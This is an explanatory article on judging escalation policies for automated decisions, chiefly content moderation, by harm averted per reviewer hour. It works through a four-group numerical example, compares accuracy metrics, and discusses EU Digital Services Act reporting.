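# Evaluating escalation policies by harm averted per reviewer hour

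## How automated decisions reach a human reviewer

Many organisations let software make decisions that people used to make, such as whether a post stays on a social network or whether an insurer pays a claim. The software makes decisions much faster than staff could check them, so people review only a small share and the rest stand. Escalation means sending an automated decision to a human reviewer, who may change it. An escalation policy is the rule for which cases go to the reviewer, and in what order.

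Which escalation policy looks best depends on what evaluators count. Suppose that under one policy, a reviewer spends an hour on short comments and restores ten harmless ones that the software had removed. Under another, the reviewer spends the hour on a few adverts with large audiences and finds one scam that the software had let through. The first policy corrects ten times as many mistakes, but the second probably prevents people from losing more money. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that evaluators of moderation software typically count mistakes, using accuracy and similar metrics. The alternative is to measure harm averted per reviewer hour, which is the harm that would have occurred without review minus the harm that occurs with it, divided by the hours that reviewers spent.

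Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six online services, including Facebook and YouTube, about how they handle harmful posts. In its 2023 report, *Content moderation in user-to-user online services*, Ofcom observed that a service can order its review queue to spare many users a mildly harmful post or to spare fewer users a very harmful one. Ofcom thought such trade-offs may be unavoidable with a finite number of moderators.

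### From the post to the queue

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a service's rules, is a large-scale example of escalation. In the sequence Ofcom describes, software compares each uploaded post with databases of known prohibited material. If nothing matches, the post goes live within seconds. Later, a classifier (a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule) or another user may flag it. Flagged posts may stay visible while they wait for a moderator.

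Some flagged posts never reach a person. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explained that Facebook's software may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain, and ranks less certain cases for the review teams. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the common form of this arrangement as two thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human queue.

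The review queue is long in absolute terms but short relative to the total volume of posts. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, produced hundreds of billions of items in three months. Meta removed under 1% of them, and by its own measurement about one removal in ten was a mistake.

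The share of the work done by people varies greatly with the kind of violation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the European Union, 19.3 million of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Automation accounted for more than 99% of spam removals, but only about 15% of removals for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. This fits Meta's account in *How technology helps prioritize review* that its software can spot repeated and obviously graphic violations, while its reviewers have better judgement on ambiguous ones. The European figures cover only removals, so they omit harmful posts that the software wrongly left up and nobody looked at.

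### Reviewer capacity

The scarce resource is the reviewer hour, one hour of a reviewer's working time. Hours are a better unit than cases because some cases take much longer to review than others. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's tool for simulating its review queues, reports that one review can take anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes. The paper also reports that working time is awkward to measure because reviewers don't spend their whole shift reviewing. One of its solutions is to time each case from when it appears on the reviewer's screen until the decision, then subtract any inactive time.

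Capacity matters even when reviewers eventually get to every case, because a harmful post gathers views while it awaits review. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, planners gave a review site in Texas an extra queue without adding staff. The share of available time that reviewers spent on cases rose only from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time from a case's arrival to its decision rose from about three minutes to about 22.

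Reviewer hours are becoming scarcer at Meta. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take on more of its enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside review firms. By June language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta intended them to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. In November Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed their complaints and Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Even if these averages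 are right, they don't show which mistakes remain or how much harm each one does. With fewer reviewers to catch those mistakes, the choice of which cases to send them matters more.

### Error probability and stakes

The two properties of a case that matter most for that choice are its error probability (the chance that the automated decision is wrong) and its stakes (the harm a wrong decision would do).

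The probability that a decision is wrong usually comes from the classifier's own estimate. If a post breaks the rules with probability *p*, leaving it up is wrong with probability *p* and removing it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Software that always picks the likelier answer therefore errs most often when *p* is near one half. But a service that removes posts only when *p* is close to 1 will leave up many that probably break a rule, and among the posts left up, the chance of error rises with *p*.

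*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, separates the calibration of a model's confidence from its ordering. Confidence is well calibrated if about 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence are right, and well ordered if the decisions with the lowest confidence are the ones most often wrong. In the test, a standard correction called temperature scaling improved every model's calibration without changing any labels, but the benefit of human review depended on how well confidence ranked the errors. Good ordering is therefore enough for a policy that sends the least certain cases to reviewers. A policy that multiplies the probability by the harm also needs good calibration, because a model that inflates small probabilities will push safe cases up the queue when their potential harm is large.

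Lykouris and Weng point out that fixed thresholds use the average harmfulness of posts of a given type. A type whose average is far from the threshold can still contain posts that vary widely in harmfulness, and a reviewer may do more good there than on a borderline type whose posts are similar. Error rates also change over time. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals on its services for a brief period in late 2025.

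Meta ranks its human review queue by three factors: severity (how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and likelihood of violating (how likely it is to break the rules). Severity and virality measure the stakes, which depend on how bad a post is and how many people will see it. For a post that is still up, likelihood of violating is the probability that leaving it up is an error. Before Meta introduced the ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on whatever users reported, and Meta acknowledges that too much of it went on minor or plainly innocent posts. Its public explanation doesn't give the factors' weights, which determine hard cases such as whether a vile post with forty readers ranks above a dubious one with four million.

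Ofcom lists nearly the same factors in its draft code of practice on illegal content. The June 2026 version, which is not yet in force, asks large and high-risk services to set review priorities by considering how many British users would encounter the item, how severe the potential harm is, and how likely the content is to be illegal. It also asks those services to set targets for speed and for the accuracy of their decisions, but not for the harm that review prevents.

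### Three kinds of routing

Uncertainty-based routing escalates the cases in which the automated decision is most likely to be wrong. The 2021 study of model-moderator collaboration used this method. A model gave every comment a review score, human moderators reviewed a fixed number of comments with the highest scores, and the model's own prediction decided the rest. Ofcom's draft code contains a version for one narrow task, matching images against a list of known child sexual abuse material. Under the draft, the service should take down what the software detects, and its moderators should look first at the matches most likely to be false.

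Stakes-based routing escalates the cases in which a wrong decision would do most harm, however confident the system is. Meta, for example, keeps people involved in what it calls its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes a separate procedure in which Meta uses human reviewers to guard against wrongly removing content it considers high-impact.

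Hybrid routing escalates decisions by a score that combines the probability of an error with the harm it would do. The simplest score is the product of the two, which is the expected harm of letting the automated decision stand. Meta's ranking is a form of hybrid routing, as are two of the three rules that Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) report from social media practice in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*. One of these multiplies the probability of a violation by the post's views in the latest period, and the other multiplies it by the views the post will probably still collect. The third rule uses the probability alone, which amounts to uncertainty-based routing for posts that are still visible.

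Hybrid scores vary in quality. A forecast of future views can draw reviewers to posts that might spread very widely but almost certainly break no rule. Gocmen and colleagues capped the forecast and added the most recent views. In a simulated queue using real view histories of YouTube videos but invented violation probabilities, their rule needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews than existing practice to prevent the same number of views of violating posts. They call this a saving in reviewer hours, but they counted reviews, and the percentage saved is the same for hours only if reviews take about equally long. Makhijani and colleagues included time directly, with a "review value" that weighs the bad experiences a review prevents against the effort it takes.

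### A worked example

A small invented example allows an exact comparison of these policies. A system makes 10,000 decisions, and the organisation that runs it has 50 reviewer hours. The cases fall into four groups that the system can tell apart. Harm is in arbitrary units, and an error in group C does 200 times as much harm as one in group A.

| Group | Cases | Chance of error | Harm per error | Minutes per review | Expected errors | Expected harm |
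|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine | 6,000 | 1% | 10 | 2 | 60 | 600 |
| B: ambiguous, small | 3,000 | 30% | 10 | 3 | 900 | 9,000 |
| C: clear-looking, large | 900 | 2% | 2,000 | 5 | 18 | 36,000 |
| D: ambiguous, large | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| All | 10,000 | | | | 998 | 65,600 |

In moderation, group B might be sarcastic comments that few people read, and group C might be posts with a huge audience that the software classifies as acceptable, nearly always correctly. If nobody reviews anything, the expected result is 998 errors and 65,600 units of harm, as shown in the last two columns. Reviewing every case would take about 458 hours, roughly nine times the hours available.

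Reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, which is called the catch rate. Unless stated otherwise, they never change a correct decision to a wrong one. The example also ignores delay, so an error does the same harm whether its case comes up for review early or late.

There are four policies for allocating the 50 hours. The easy-cases policy starts with group A, where the system is most often right. Nobody would design it to reduce harm, but a service can end up with something like it by working through whatever arrives, as Meta's reviewers did when user reports filled their queue. The uncertainty policy starts with B, which has the highest chance of error, and the stakes policy starts with C, where an error does most harm. The hybrid policy ranks cases by expected harm, which is the chance of error multiplied by the harm an error would do. Expected harm per case is 200 in D, 40 in C,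 3 in B and 0.1 in A, so this policy starts with D and then moves to C. Reviewers can't finish A, B or C in 50 hours, so under each of the first three policies they review cases from only one group. Under the hybrid policy, they finish D in a little over 33 hours and spend the remaining time on C.

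## Accuracy measures and why easy cases inflate them

Evaluators can judge an escalation policy by at least four different percentages. Their names are little help in telling them apart, because platforms sometimes use the same name for different metrics, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). The surest way to identify a percentage is to look at its denominator, the set of cases it is a share of.

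### Four percentages and their denominators

Deferral accuracy is the share of escalated cases whose final decision is right (researchers often call escalation "deferral"). Moderation teams calculate something close to it by having someone re-check past reviews, and TSPA calls the result the quality rate. Deferral accuracy covers only cases that reviewers saw, so it leaves out every error in the cases they never opened. It also doesn't account for whether the software had already decided correctly, so a reviewer who confirms a correct removal adds one right decision to the count without changing anything.

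System accuracy is the share of all cases, escalated or not, whose final decision is right. It's a weighted average that depends on coverage, the share of cases the automated system decides alone:

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy of the unreviewed decisions + (1 − coverage) × deferral accuracy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to compare 16 AI agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold went to human review. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. For two of the agents, accuracy when working alone did not reveal how much their need for human review differed. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5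 on 72.5%, but to meet the same target of 76% system accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians would reach the right answer in 90% of escalated cases, whichever cases those were. They acknowledged that the true figure may change with the policy because escalation tends to pick out harder cases. Because the agents' unreviewed answers were always less than 90% accurate, the assumption also meant that no policy could raise average accuracy above 90%.

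System accuracy is the most complete of the four measures because its denominator includes every case. But it counts a trivial error and a disastrous one equally, and it doesn't include reviewer hours. Chatrath and colleagues address the first problem by letting an organisation set a separate limit on severe failures.

A third percentage is the share of the model's errors that the policy escalates, which Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) call error capture in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*. They simulated classifiers that average the predictions of several models, and compared starting the review queue with the cases whose average prediction was least certain against starting it with the cases on which the models disagreed most. With room to review 10% of cases, ordering by disagreement captured 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ordering by uncertainty. The classifiers'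 decisions were identical under both orderings, so the whole difference came from the ordering, which makes error capture a good test of a queue.

The denominator of error capture contains only errors, so it leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers must read to find them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a rule that escalated 93.2% of a model's errors, but only by sending 74.8% of all cases to review. Bernardino and Aparicio note that error capture also doesn't show whether reviewers correct the errors or how much time they save.

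Policies that escalate the same number of cases can require different numbers of reviewer hours. In the worked example, 10% of the cases is 1,000. Reviewing 1,000 cases from group A would take about 33 hours, 1,000 from group B would take 50, and the 1,000 cases in groups C and D combined would take about 108.

The last of the four measures, correctness of the choice to escalate, is the share of cases in which the system was right to escalate or right not to, according to some rule about costs. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked language models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic. They also told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. The model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating.

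The researchers scored these choices by treating a wrong action as four times as bad as an escalation, so the right choice is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose correctly 62.0% of the time at first, and 78.8% of the time when the researchers told it this ratio and let it reason at length. With the same changes, GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1%.

This denominator includes every choice but leaves out how much loss each wrong one causes. Suppose an escalation carries a loss of 1 unit and an error a loss of 4. Acting on a prediction that is 74% likely to be right has an expected loss of 1.04 units, 0.04 more than escalating. Acting on a coin toss has an expected loss of 2 units, 1 more than escalating. Each counts as one wrong choice, although the second adds 25 times as much avoidable loss. The score also requires these losses to be known and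 constant across cases, a limitation that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge.

### The four policies compared

In the worked example, the easy-cases policy uses the 50 reviewer hours for 1,500 two-minute reviews, all of them in group A. The software was wrong on 15 of these cases. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers correct 12 of the errors and miss three, so 1,497 of the 1,500 decisions are right, a deferral accuracy of 99.8%. Review lowers the expected number of errors across the whole system from 998 to 986, which raises system accuracy from 90.02% to 90.14%.

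The same steps give the figures for the other policies. The final column uses the four-to-one cost rule from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. Only group B has a chance of error above 25%, so under that rule the right choice is to escalate all of B and nothing else.

| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Deferral accuracy | System accuracy | Share of errors escalated | Correct choices to escalate or not |
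|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (A) | 1,500 | 15 | 12 | 99.8% | 90.14% | 1.5% | 55% |
| Stakes (C) | 600 | 12 | 9.6 | 99.6% | 90.12% | 1.2% | 64% |
| Hybrid (D, then C) | 300 | 24 | 19.2 | 98.4% | 90.21% | 2.4% | 67% |
| Uncertainty (B) | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 94.0% | 92.42% | 30.1% | 80% |

The easy-cases policy has the highest deferral accuracy of the four, while the uncertainty policy has the lowest deferral accuracy but by far the highest system accuracy. An organisation that reported only deferral accuracy would therefore choose the easy-cases policy, under which reviewers correct 12 small errors in 50 hours.

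System accuracy avoids that mistake but does not account for harm. The uncertainty policy comes first because reviewers correct 240 errors, each as small as the errors in group A. The stakes policy comes last, although each error reviewers correct under it would have done 200 times as much harm. Under the rule in the final column, reviewing nothing would count as the correct choice in 70% of cases, so the hybrid policy, at 67%, scores worse than having no reviewers.

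Easy cases inflate deferral accuracy because most of the figure comes from the software. If the software is right on a share *m* of the escalated cases, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and spoil nothing, then

deferral accuracy = *m* + *c*(1 − *m*)

In group A, where *m* is 99%, a reviewer who approved every case unread would have a deferral accuracy of 99.0%. In group B, where *m* is 70%, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors reach only 94.0%, and they would have to catch 96.7% to match that 99.0%. A change in deferral accuracy can therefore mean that reviewers got better or worse, or just that the policy sent them a different mix of cases. For the same reason, one assumed accuracy for reviewed decisions, like the 90% in the hospital study, can't suit every policy. The reviewers in the worked example have the same catch rate throughout, but their final accuracy differs by almost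 six percentage points between groups A and B.

Easy cases also inflate system accuracy, because they add mostly correct decisions to the total. Suppose the same system made 90,000 more group A decisions and the organisation still had 50 reviewer hours. System accuracy without review would rise from 90.02% to 98.10%, although the software would be no better at any kind of case. The gap between the best and worst policies would shrink from 2.30 percentage points to 0.23, although reviewers would correct as many errors under each policy as before. On a service that handles billions of mostly harmless posts, a large improvement in review may change system accuracy only in the third or fourth decimal place.

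### When review makes accuracy worse

So far the reviewers in the example have never changed a right decision to a wrong one. Real reviewers sometimes do, so review can add errors. If the model is right on a fraction *m* of *n* escalated cases, and the final decisions after review are right on a fraction *a*, then review changes the number of right decisions by *n*(*a* − *m*). Decisions outside the set stay the same, so review raises overall accuracy only if *a* is greater than *m*, that is, if reviewers are more accurate than the model on those particular cases. Yu and colleagues prove this break-even condition and find that it holds for simulated reviewers of river-temperature predictions.

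It is therefore a mistake to compare reviewers' overall accuracy with the model's. Suppose that reviewers are right on 98% of cases in group A and the model is right on 99%. Among the 1,500 cases that reviewers get through, the model made 15 errors, and there are 30 after review. This could happen if reviewers caught 12 of the 15 errors, as before, but also reversed 27 of the 1,485 correct decisions. The organisation would report a deferral accuracy of 98%, still four percentage points above the figure for the uncertainty policy. Yet its reviewers would have spent 50 hours doubling the errors in the cases they saw, and system accuracy would have fallen from 90.02% to 89.87%.

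In terms of the catch rate *c*, review improves accuracy only when *c*(1 − *m*) is greater than *sm*, where *s* is the share of the right decisions they see that reviewers wrongly reverse. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers in group B could reverse up to 34% of the right decisions before review lowered accuracy. The limit is 20% in D, 1.6% in C and 0.8% in A. The easy-cases and stakes policies both escalate cases on which the software is nearly always right, so they need reviewers who very rarely overrule it by mistake.

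An organisation can turn this into a requirement on its reviewers. For a given policy and target, Chatrath and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate on reviewed cases at which the system would still qualify. If the organisation's re-checks show that its reviewers fall below that rate, it needs better reviewers or a different policy.

Falling short of the break-even point is a reason to doubt a policy but not always to drop it, because the errors reviewers introduce may matter less than the ones they correct. TSPA gives the example of posts that signal an imminent risk of serious physical harm. It may be worth encouraging reviewers to remove posts in this category when in doubt, even if they wrongly remove several for every dangerous one they would otherwise have missed. This would lower accuracy but probably make people safer.

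### Accuracy reporting in practice and in law

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Services that use automation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of that automation, along with its purposes and any safeguards. The article doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy.

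The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a template for reporting the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, separately for each type of moderation system. Precision is the share of removed content that did break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught. The instructions contain no formulas for these figures. Each service chooses its own indicators, explains them and justifies the choice, so two services could report different things under the same heading.

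Services published their first reports in the common format in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The reports from very large platforms and search engines covered the second half of 2025. In *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, Maynard puts the figures from 30 services side by side and notes that these were the first reports to follow the full template, including precision and recall.

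The template requires neither deferral accuracy nor system accuracy. The accuracy figures it does require describe the software alone, but a service's escalation policy can still change them. In the worked example, the software is right on 90.02% of all 10,000 cases. Under the uncertainty policy, 1,000 ambiguous cases go to reviewers, and the software is right on 92.24% of the 9,000 it still decides alone. The figure rises because 300 errors have moved into the queue, even before a reviewer has corrected any of them. Under the easy-cases policy, the figure falls to 88.44%. A service could therefore report more accurate automation after changing only which cases it escalates. A risk–coverage curve plots how the error rate of the unreviewed decisions changes with coverage, the share of cases the software decides alone.

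The choice of denominator matters just as much in figures that companies publicise. According to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, TikTok reported that its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. The 97.6% covers only posts on which the software acted, so it can't reflect harmful posts that the software left alone. It's also an average over everything from obvious spam to difficult judgements, so a large volume of spam would raise it, just as group A raises system accuracy.

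In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy information that platforms have so far supplied under Article 15 "essentially meaningless". Davy is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety at Canva. Davy argues that large platforms already estimate precision and recall for their own use. In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish such figures. The template's request for precision and recall partly meets this recommendation, but it applies only to automated decisions and leaves the definitions to the services.

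Without reliable accuracy figures, outsiders tend to rely on appeals, which Article 15 also requires services to count. Davy shows that appeals data can establish little. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Meta was probably removing more innocent posts, but these figures can't show how many, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and some groups appeal much more readily than others. TSPA makes a similar point about the overturn rate, the share of decisions that a service reverses on appeal. A low rate can mean that most decisions were right or that users have given up appealing.

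### Where accuracy is enough

Accuracy has advantages over a measure of harm. An evaluator who uses it doesn't have to decide how many wrongly removed jokes are as bad as one successful scam. People who disagree about that can still agree that a particular decision broke the service's rules and count it as an error. Accuracy also avoids some political difficulties. TSPA observes that putting a price on particular kinds of review can bring a company's financial motives into conflict with protecting its users.

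Accuracy is also easy to audit. An auditor can estimate deferral accuracy by re-checking a random sample of completed reviews. For system accuracy, the sample has to include cases that nobody reviewed, but it can still be fairly small. In the worked example, re-checking 400 of the 10,000 decisions would usually give a figure within three percentage points of the truth. That is precise enough to check an organisation's claim that its system is about 90% accurate, but not to distinguish between four policies that differ by at most 2.3 points.

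System accuracy ranks policies correctly when every error does the same harm, every review takes the same time, and the policies review equal numbers of cases. Harm averted is then proportional to the net number of errors corrected, and every policy uses the same number of reviewer hours, so the policy with the highest system accuracy also averts the most harm per hour. In a queue of short comments with similarly small audiences, harm and review time may come close to uniform, and an evaluator would gain little from constructing a harm scale.

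Deferral accuracy can fail even when all errors do equal harm and all reviews take equal time. Suppose that every error in the worked example did 10 units of harm and every review took three minutes, so that reviewers could see 1,000 cases from either group A or group B. They would correct eight errors in A and 240 in B, but deferral accuracy would still be higher for A (99.8%) than for B (94.0%). System accuracy would correctly rank B first. The actual cases in the example, however, differ widely in both harm and review time.

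## Harm averted per reviewer hour, defined and calculated

Evaluators have to estimate the harm that review prevents, because once a case has been corrected, nobody can observe the harm it would have caused. An organisation can calculate the harm it expects a review to avert before the review takes place. The calculation combines several factors, and omitting any of them can put the wrong cases at the top of the queue.

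### Building the formula

The hybrid policy in the worked example already ranks cases by multiplying the first two factors, the chance of error and the harm per error. If it ranked them by harm per error alone, group C would come first, even though a C case left alone does 40 units of harm on average and a D case does 200.

A ranking that ignored the harm per error would put group B first, although a group B case causes only 3 units of harm on average without review. The unit can be money lost, views of harmful posts, or points on a scale that somebody has to set.

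Reviewers prevent only part of this expected harm, because they miss some errors. Throughout the example, they catch 80% of the errors they review. If they caught only 10% of those in group C, perhaps because the scams there look just like ordinary adverts, the stakes policy would avert 48 units an hour instead of 384, the same as the uncertainty policy. The harm averted by the hybrid policy would fall less, from 448 units an hour to 336, because reviewers spend two-thirds of their hours under that policy on group D.

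Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this factor using 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They compared two review queues of 144 answers each. One ranked answers by the risk that they were wrong. The other multiplied that risk by how easily someone could repair the suspected kind of error and by how serious the error was. The queues held almost the same number of wrong answers, but the source documents were sufficient to repair about 43 in the first queue and about 102 in the second.

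No people reviewed these answers, and the researchers assigned the repairability scores themselves, so the test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice. It also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer, which is often all a content moderator needs to do. The second queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because some of the worst, such as mistaken conclusions, were hard to repair. An organisation that ranks cases by how easily reviewers can fix them should check that it isn't neglecting harm that reviewers could prevent with better tools or training.

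A reviewer who spots an error may be too late to prevent all the harm. An insurer that wrongly refused a claim can pay it weeks later and undo much of the damage, but a platform can't take back the views that a scam has already had. The formula must therefore include the share of the harm that correction can still prevent or undo. If the posts in group C had already reached seven-eighths of their eventual audience when reviewers opened them, each review would avert 4 units instead of 32. An hour on group C would then avert no more harm than an hour on fresh cases from group B. For this reason, Makhijani and colleagues recommend forecasting a post's remaining views at the time of review rather than when it enters the queue.

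Reviewers also do harm when they overturn correct decisions. Suppose they reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see, and each wrong reversal does as much harm as an error in the same group. In 50 hours on group A, they would prevent 120 units of harm and cause 148.5, so the organisation would do better not to review those cases. For 50 hours on group C, the net benefit would fall from 19,200 units to 7,440.

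The two kinds of mistake may do different amounts of harm. If removing an innocent post with a large audience did 200 units of harm, a tenth as much as leaving up a scam, the net benefit in group C would be 18,024 units. Reviewers could wrongly reverse about 16% of the correct decisions there before review did more harm than good, compared with a limit of 1.6% when review is judged by accuracy.

The last factor is review time. A review averts 160 units in group D and 32 in group C, five times as much per case in D. But a D review takes 20 minutes and a C review takes five, so an hour averts 480 units in D and 384 in C, which makes an hour on D worth 1.25 times an hour on C. If D reviews took 30 minutes, an hour on D would avert 320 units, less than an hour on C. A hybrid policy that left out review time would then still put D first, spend all 50 hours there and avert 16,000 units, which is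 less than the stakes policy averts.

For one case, or a group of similar cases, the whole formula is:

harm averted per hour = [*e* × *h* × *c* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *s* × *w*] ÷ *t*

Here *e* is the chance of error, *h* is the harm per error, *c* is the catch rate, and *r* is the share of the harm that correction can still prevent or undo. The second term subtracts the harm from wrong reversals, where *s* is the share of right decisions that reviewers overturn and *w* is the harm per wrong reversal. Review time in hours is *t*. In the worked example, *r* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the formula reduces to *e* × *h* × *c* ÷ *t*.

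An organisation can collect much of what it needs by logging the result of each review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, distinguishes four results: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or refers an unclear case to someone else. The first two determine the catch rate, and the third determines the rate of wrong reversals. The fourth adds to review time because a second person must review the case. Lonkar's framework is theoretical and comes with no data. Logging these results also requires someone to establish the right answer independently of the reviewer.

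The formula can give the wrong result when it multiplies the averages of quantities that are correlated. Suppose that half the errors in group C do 3,800 units of harm and half do 200, which still averages 2,000. If reviewers catch all of the large errors and 60% of the small ones, the average catch rate is still 80%. Multiplying the two averages gives 1,600 units averted per error, but the true figure is 1,960. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by splitting the group into large and small errors, if the system can tell them apart in advance, or by adding up the harm averted error by error afterwards.

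Published scores rely on similar assumptions. Gocmen and colleagues multiply a post's probability of breaking a rule by its views. This gives the correct expected value only if rule-breaking posts get about as many views as other posts with the same score, which they acknowledge they didn't formally test. If rule-breaking posts spread faster, the product would understate the value of reviewing them.

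### The example at 50 hours

With the formula, the four groups in the worked example compare as follows.

| Group | Harm averted per case | Minutes per review | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine | 0.08 | 2 | 2.4 |
| B: ambiguous, small | 2.4 | 3 | 48 |
| C: clear-looking, large | 32 | 5 | 384 |
| D: ambiguous, large | 160 | 20 | 480 |

The result for each of the three policies that stay within one group is that group's hourly figure multiplied by 50. Under the hybrid policy, the 100 reviews in D avert 16,000 units, and the next 200 reviews, in C, avert another 6,400.

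| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Harm averted | Harm averted per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (D, then C) | 300 | 19.2 | 22,400 | 448 |
| Stakes (C) | 600 | 9.6 | 19,200 | 384 |
| Uncertainty (B) | 1,000 | 240 | 2,400 | 48 |
| Easy cases (A) | 1,500 | 12 | 120 | 2.4 |

The stakes policy has the lowest system accuracy of the four, but it averts eight times as much harm as the uncertainty policy, which has the highest. The easy-cases policy has the best deferral accuracy but averts almost no harm. Even the hybrid policy averts only about a third of the 65,600 units of harm that would occur without review.

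The stakes policy stays ahead of the uncertainty policy unless the harm per error in group C is below 250 units, an eighth of the assumed figure. The hybrid policy's lead over the stakes policy is much more sensitive to the harm figures. If an error in group D did 800 units of harm instead of 1,000, the two policies would tie at 19,200. An evaluator with only rough harm estimates could safely reject the uncertainty policy here, but couldn't confidently choose between the other two.

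A policy's hourly figure is the total harm averted in its cases divided by the total reviewer hours. Averaging the hourly figures of individual cases is a mistake, because it counts a five-minute review as heavily as a 20-minute one. For the hybrid policy, it would give 416 units an hour instead of 448.

### Ranking cases by value per minute

If reviewer time is the only limit, reviewers should take cases in order of harm averted per minute. If they are working on cases that avert 1 unit a minute while cases that would avert 6 are waiting, each minute moved to the waiting cases gains 5 units. Such gains remain possible until reviewers are working on the cases that avert the most harm per minute. Makhijani and colleagues list this approach among the simple formulas for ordering a queue, under the names "Smith's rule" and "bang-per-buck".

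The argument assumes that reviewers can divide their time freely between cases. But half a review may be worth nothing, so reviewers have to choose which whole cases to fit into a fixed amount of time, which is known as the knapsack problem. Suppose a reviewer has one hour left and two cases waiting. Reviewing one takes ten minutes and averts 100 units of harm, and reviewing the other takes the full hour and averts 500. The shorter review averts more harm per minute, but a reviewer who starts with it no longer has time for the longer one and averts 100 units instead of 500.

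If reviewers work down the ranking and stop at the first case that doesn't fit, they lose at most the value of that one case compared with the best possible selection. This loss hardly matters when cases are many and small. In the worked example, no single case is worth more than 160 units, or 0.7% of what the hybrid policy averts in 50 hours. A small team handling long investigations could lose a lot, so it would do better to compare whole combinations of cases. Park and colleagues make the same distinction, but they treated every answer in their test as taking the same effort to review, so they didn't test the effect of time.

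Ranking by value per minute also requires a forecast of how long each review will take. Makhijani and colleagues note that the accuracy of their "review value" depends on predictions of both views and review time. An organisation that underestimates how long its hardest cases take will rank them too high, just as a hybrid policy would overvalue group D if those reviews actually took 30 minutes.

### The average hour and the marginal hour

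The hybrid policy averts an average of 448 units of harm per reviewer hour. Reviewers avert 480 units an hour while they work on group D and 384 once they move to C. At 50 hours they are still working on C, so the marginal hour, the next hour that the organisation could add or remove, is worth 384 units. If the organisation cut ten hours, it would avert 3,840 fewer units, not the 4,480 calculated from the average.

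The gap grows as reviewers run out of valuable cases. After about 108 hours, they have finished groups D and C and averted an average of roughly 414 units of harm an hour. The next hour goes to group B and averts 48 units. An organisation that could avert 100 units by spending that hour on something else, such as improving the software, should stop reviewing at this point, even though the average is still high.

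The same reasoning applies to the length of each review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts while other tasks wait, and weighs the loss from a missed error against the extra waiting that the review creates for other tasks. Extending a check is therefore worthwhile only while the extra time prevents more loss than it causes elsewhere in the queue.

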